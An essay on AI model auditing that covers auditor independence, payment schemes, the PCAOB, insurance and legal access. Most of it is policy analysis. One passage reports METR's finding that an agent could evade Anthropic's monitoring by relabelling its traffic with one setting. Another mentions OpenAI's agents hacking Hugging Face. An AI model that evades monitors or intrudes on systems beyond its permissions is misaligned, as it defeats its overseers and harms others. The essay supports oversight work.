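The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found this system largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher.

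For two years the researchers left some plants under the old rules and changed the rules for others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies re-checked the auditors' reports at random.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

The auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the share of plants falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants then reduced their emissions. This last result is especially relevant to AI because the reform was aimed at the auditors but also changed what the plants did. Presumably their managers expected the regulator to act on honest readings.

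Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so these results don't show how much each part contributed. An industry that adopted the central pool without the re-checks might benefit much less.

### A market with few clients and few experts

The conflict of interest is probably worse in AI than it was in Gujarat. If an audit firm has 100 factories as clients and they all pay the same fee, losing one costs the firm 1% of its income. A firm with six AI developers as clients would lose a sixth. A developer wouldn't have to threaten to leave, since the auditor could work out the loss itself. This strengthens the case for paying auditors centrally.

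Assigning checkers at random would be harder, because few teams are qualified and a new team needs time to learn a company's systems. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, which covered only traffic labelled as coming from the programming tool Claude Code. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its traffic and avoid the monitoring entirely. METR noted that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a team that changed every year might miss them.

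Re-checking is also harder for AI than for factory emissions. An agency in Gujarat could compare a factory's emissions with a legal limit, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, and nobody could award a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer. Re-checks would work well for narrower facts. A second team could use the logs to check whether the first had run the tests it described, or whether it had correctly reported when staff first used a model.

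The Gujarat plants also had to meet pollution standards that a regulator enforced. Without enforced standards, honest audits of AI developers might not change how the developers behave. An AI version of the reform might therefore combine central payment of auditors, re-checks on matters of fact and legal duties to act on the results. An administrator could choose among the few qualified teams and keep each one for two or three years. This would preserve some of the independence of random assignment while retaining some expertise.

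### Who pays AI evaluators now

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, and found that the developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, supported by a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. Some of these organisations received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The paper covers only disclosed funding.

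Anthropic's contract with Accenture is the clearest current example of this conflict of interest. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attacking its newest models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. When it announced the contract, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet.

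A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, but Anthropic pays it and it relies heavily on Anthropic's software to write code, so it does not clearly meet that standard.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. METR is better funded than most evaluators, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

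Checkers can face social as well as financial pressure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since they would treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

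In May and November, METR published critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence against the charge that evaluators are soft on their hosts. The reviews don't resolve the concern about authority, however. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the website Just Security, the lawyer Evelyn Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The arrangement already gives the public information it would not otherwise have. Whether it amounts to oversight depends on what happens when the evaluators and the company disagree about something expensive, such as delaying a release. The evaluators can publish their view, subject to Anthropic's right to redact confidential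 material, but they can't stop the release.

### The gap in the White House accord

Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the White House accord should have defined independence. The accord does not rule out Desai's example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then assesses them. A firm could also agree to examine only a few minor risks and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

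Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, submit to independent quality reviews and state in their reports what they left out. Desai's preference for accreditation calls for some caution because Schellman, Desai's firm, sells accredited assurance. Still, disclosure and a clear statement of scope would help customers whichever firm did the work.

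Desai also argues that technical evaluators and professional auditors need each other. Evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors have experience judging management, controls and evidence. This seems right for the example claim, because a specialist in model behaviour could judge whether the safety tests were any good, but an ordinary auditor might be better at discovering that somebody had changed the dates.

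### Comparing the remedies

Most proposed remedies would make auditors more honest or more competent, but fewer would give anyone a new reason to act on their findings.

| Remedy | Who would choose and pay the auditor | Who would gain a reason to act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An administrator would choose, and all the developers would pay in | Nobody new |
| Public funding | A government agency | The agency, if it had legal powers |
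| Body that oversees auditors | Usually the company | Nobody new, because the body would discipline auditors and not developers |
| Accreditation | The company, from an approved list | Nobody new |
| Cooling-off periods | Usually the company | Nobody new |
| Insurance | The company or its insurer | The insurer, which would pay for covered damage |
| Procurement rules | The company, to the buyer's standard | The buyer, who could go elsewhere |

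With a pooled fund, no developer pays its auditor directly. But if six developers ran the fund, a strict auditor could lose the business of all six at once. A compulsory levy with an independent administrator would avoid this problem. Public money would too, but a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race may not welcome unfavorable findings about them.

Cooling-off periods stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a job at the company they evaluate. Nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and financial auditors all face them. They would cause more problems in AI because there are so few experts, and people may not join an audit firm if doing so limits where they can work next. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect disclosing and carefully managing conflicts of interest to be particularly important, and think it would be a mistake to exclude everyone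 who has had a connection with a frontier developer. They also suggest that evaluators embedded in a company have their findings periodically reviewed by colleagues who work outside it.

Accreditation would let buyers distinguish competent auditors from firms that merely advertise AI expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for specialities. An accreditor that set its requirements too high too early could leave only a few large firms accredited, and they might not be the ones that know most about AI.

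### The accounting regulator's record

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The AI body would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Fees from listed companies and stockbrokers fund it, so it doesn't depend on audit firms for income. But the companies still hire and pay their own auditors, through a committee of the board. The auditors the PCAOB oversees therefore still have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

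Inspections of financial auditors have a mixed record. In 46% of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the controls behind them. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits, since inspectors concentrate on risky ones, but they are still high for a profession that had been inspected for two decades.

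The inspections have also been vulnerable. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after some of its staff used stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised their work on those audits beforehand. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG were central to the scheme. An overseer of AI auditors would need cooling-off rules for its own staff too.

On the other hand, the public knows about these failures because the PCAOB inspects auditors and publishes the results. Nobody produces a comparable figure for AI evaluators. A similar body for AI would have only a handful of developers to cover, so it might be able to review every audit, while the PCAOB reviews a sample. It would also need reviewers at least as expert as the auditors, and finding them may be harder.

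### Insurance and procurement

An insurer loses money if it relies on an audit that understates risk. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million of damage by the developer's AI agents and estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year. It must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If a rigorous audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the break-even price falls to $5 million. The saving would pay for a basic audit several times over. The insurer would also have good reason to reject an auditor known for leniency.

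Insurance works best for damage that is fairly common and limited in size. Insurers have little experience with rare AI disasters, and no policy could cover the worst of them. A developer with $500 million of cover and few assets would also have little more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion loss than a $1 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions, so that everyone knows who would pay.

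Governments can also refuse to buy from developers without a suitable audit, or without explicit insurance for AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Governments can set purchasing rules without passing a general law on AI, and losing a large contract may matter more to a developer than a fine of $1 million. But the threat to buy elsewhere or not at all is only credible if the buyer can manage without the product. A defence ministry that has built its systems around one company's model will be slow to reject it over a bad audit.

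If the rule covers only the product for sale, the audit may not include models the company uses internally. A buyer who cared about the example claim would have to ask for an audit of the whole company.

### Access by permission or by law

Developers have so far let evaluators in voluntarily, and this has produced useful work. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, according to Charnock and colleagues, because the company agreed to more visits when questions remained. No American law entitled them to this access. But the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at relevant data on the infrastructure, and the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

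A company can also refuse to be evaluated. In September 2026, the month Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, but if developers choose when to invite evaluators, they may do so mostly when they expect good results, and the published findings will then make the industry look better than it is.

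Inspectors in older industries have a legal right of access to sites such as nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses, even if their last report was critical. American slaughterhouses, for example, may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

Requiring audits by law has drawbacks. A company that must admit an auditor may hand over only what the statute lists, while one that volunteers might explain where its systems are weak. The law must also define an audit, which is difficult while the methods are still changing. A badly designed requirement may achieve little. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires employers to commission audits but lets them choose the auditors and decide whether the law applies to them.

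The law should set a minimum, and voluntary work should go further. Without specifying particular tests, the law could bar developers from ending an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding and from blocking publication of the conclusions. It could also require developers to respond publicly to every serious finding within, say, 90 days. A developer could report a repair, dispute the evidence or explain why it accepts the risk, and could delay the technical details if they would help attackers. Researchers would then know how developers responded to findings like the 154 in the Belfer study.

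Charnock and colleagues recommend a voluntary system in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and developers publish a plan for the recommendations they accept. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, concerns that nobody else had dealt with would go to a government agency.

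### After an evaluator finds model C

Suppose a company claims, "We run no model internally until it has passed our safety tests," and an outside evaluator discovers that programmers have been using the untested model C. If the company chose the evaluator and pays for the evaluation, a manager might suggest that the programmers were really testing the model, so the report needn't mention it. An evaluator who wants the contract renewed might accept this. If a central fund paid instead, and a second team re-checked a sample of the logs, the evaluator would risk less by reporting the use of model C, and the second team might notice if the report left it out.

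The company might then withdraw the model without telling anyone. That would deal with the immediate danger, but customers who had relied on the claim would not learn it was false, and the Belfer researchers would find no response to count. With quarterly reports and a duty to answer them, the company would have to explain publicly how its staff came to use model C. The evaluator could check the logs again three months later to see whether staff had gone back to it.
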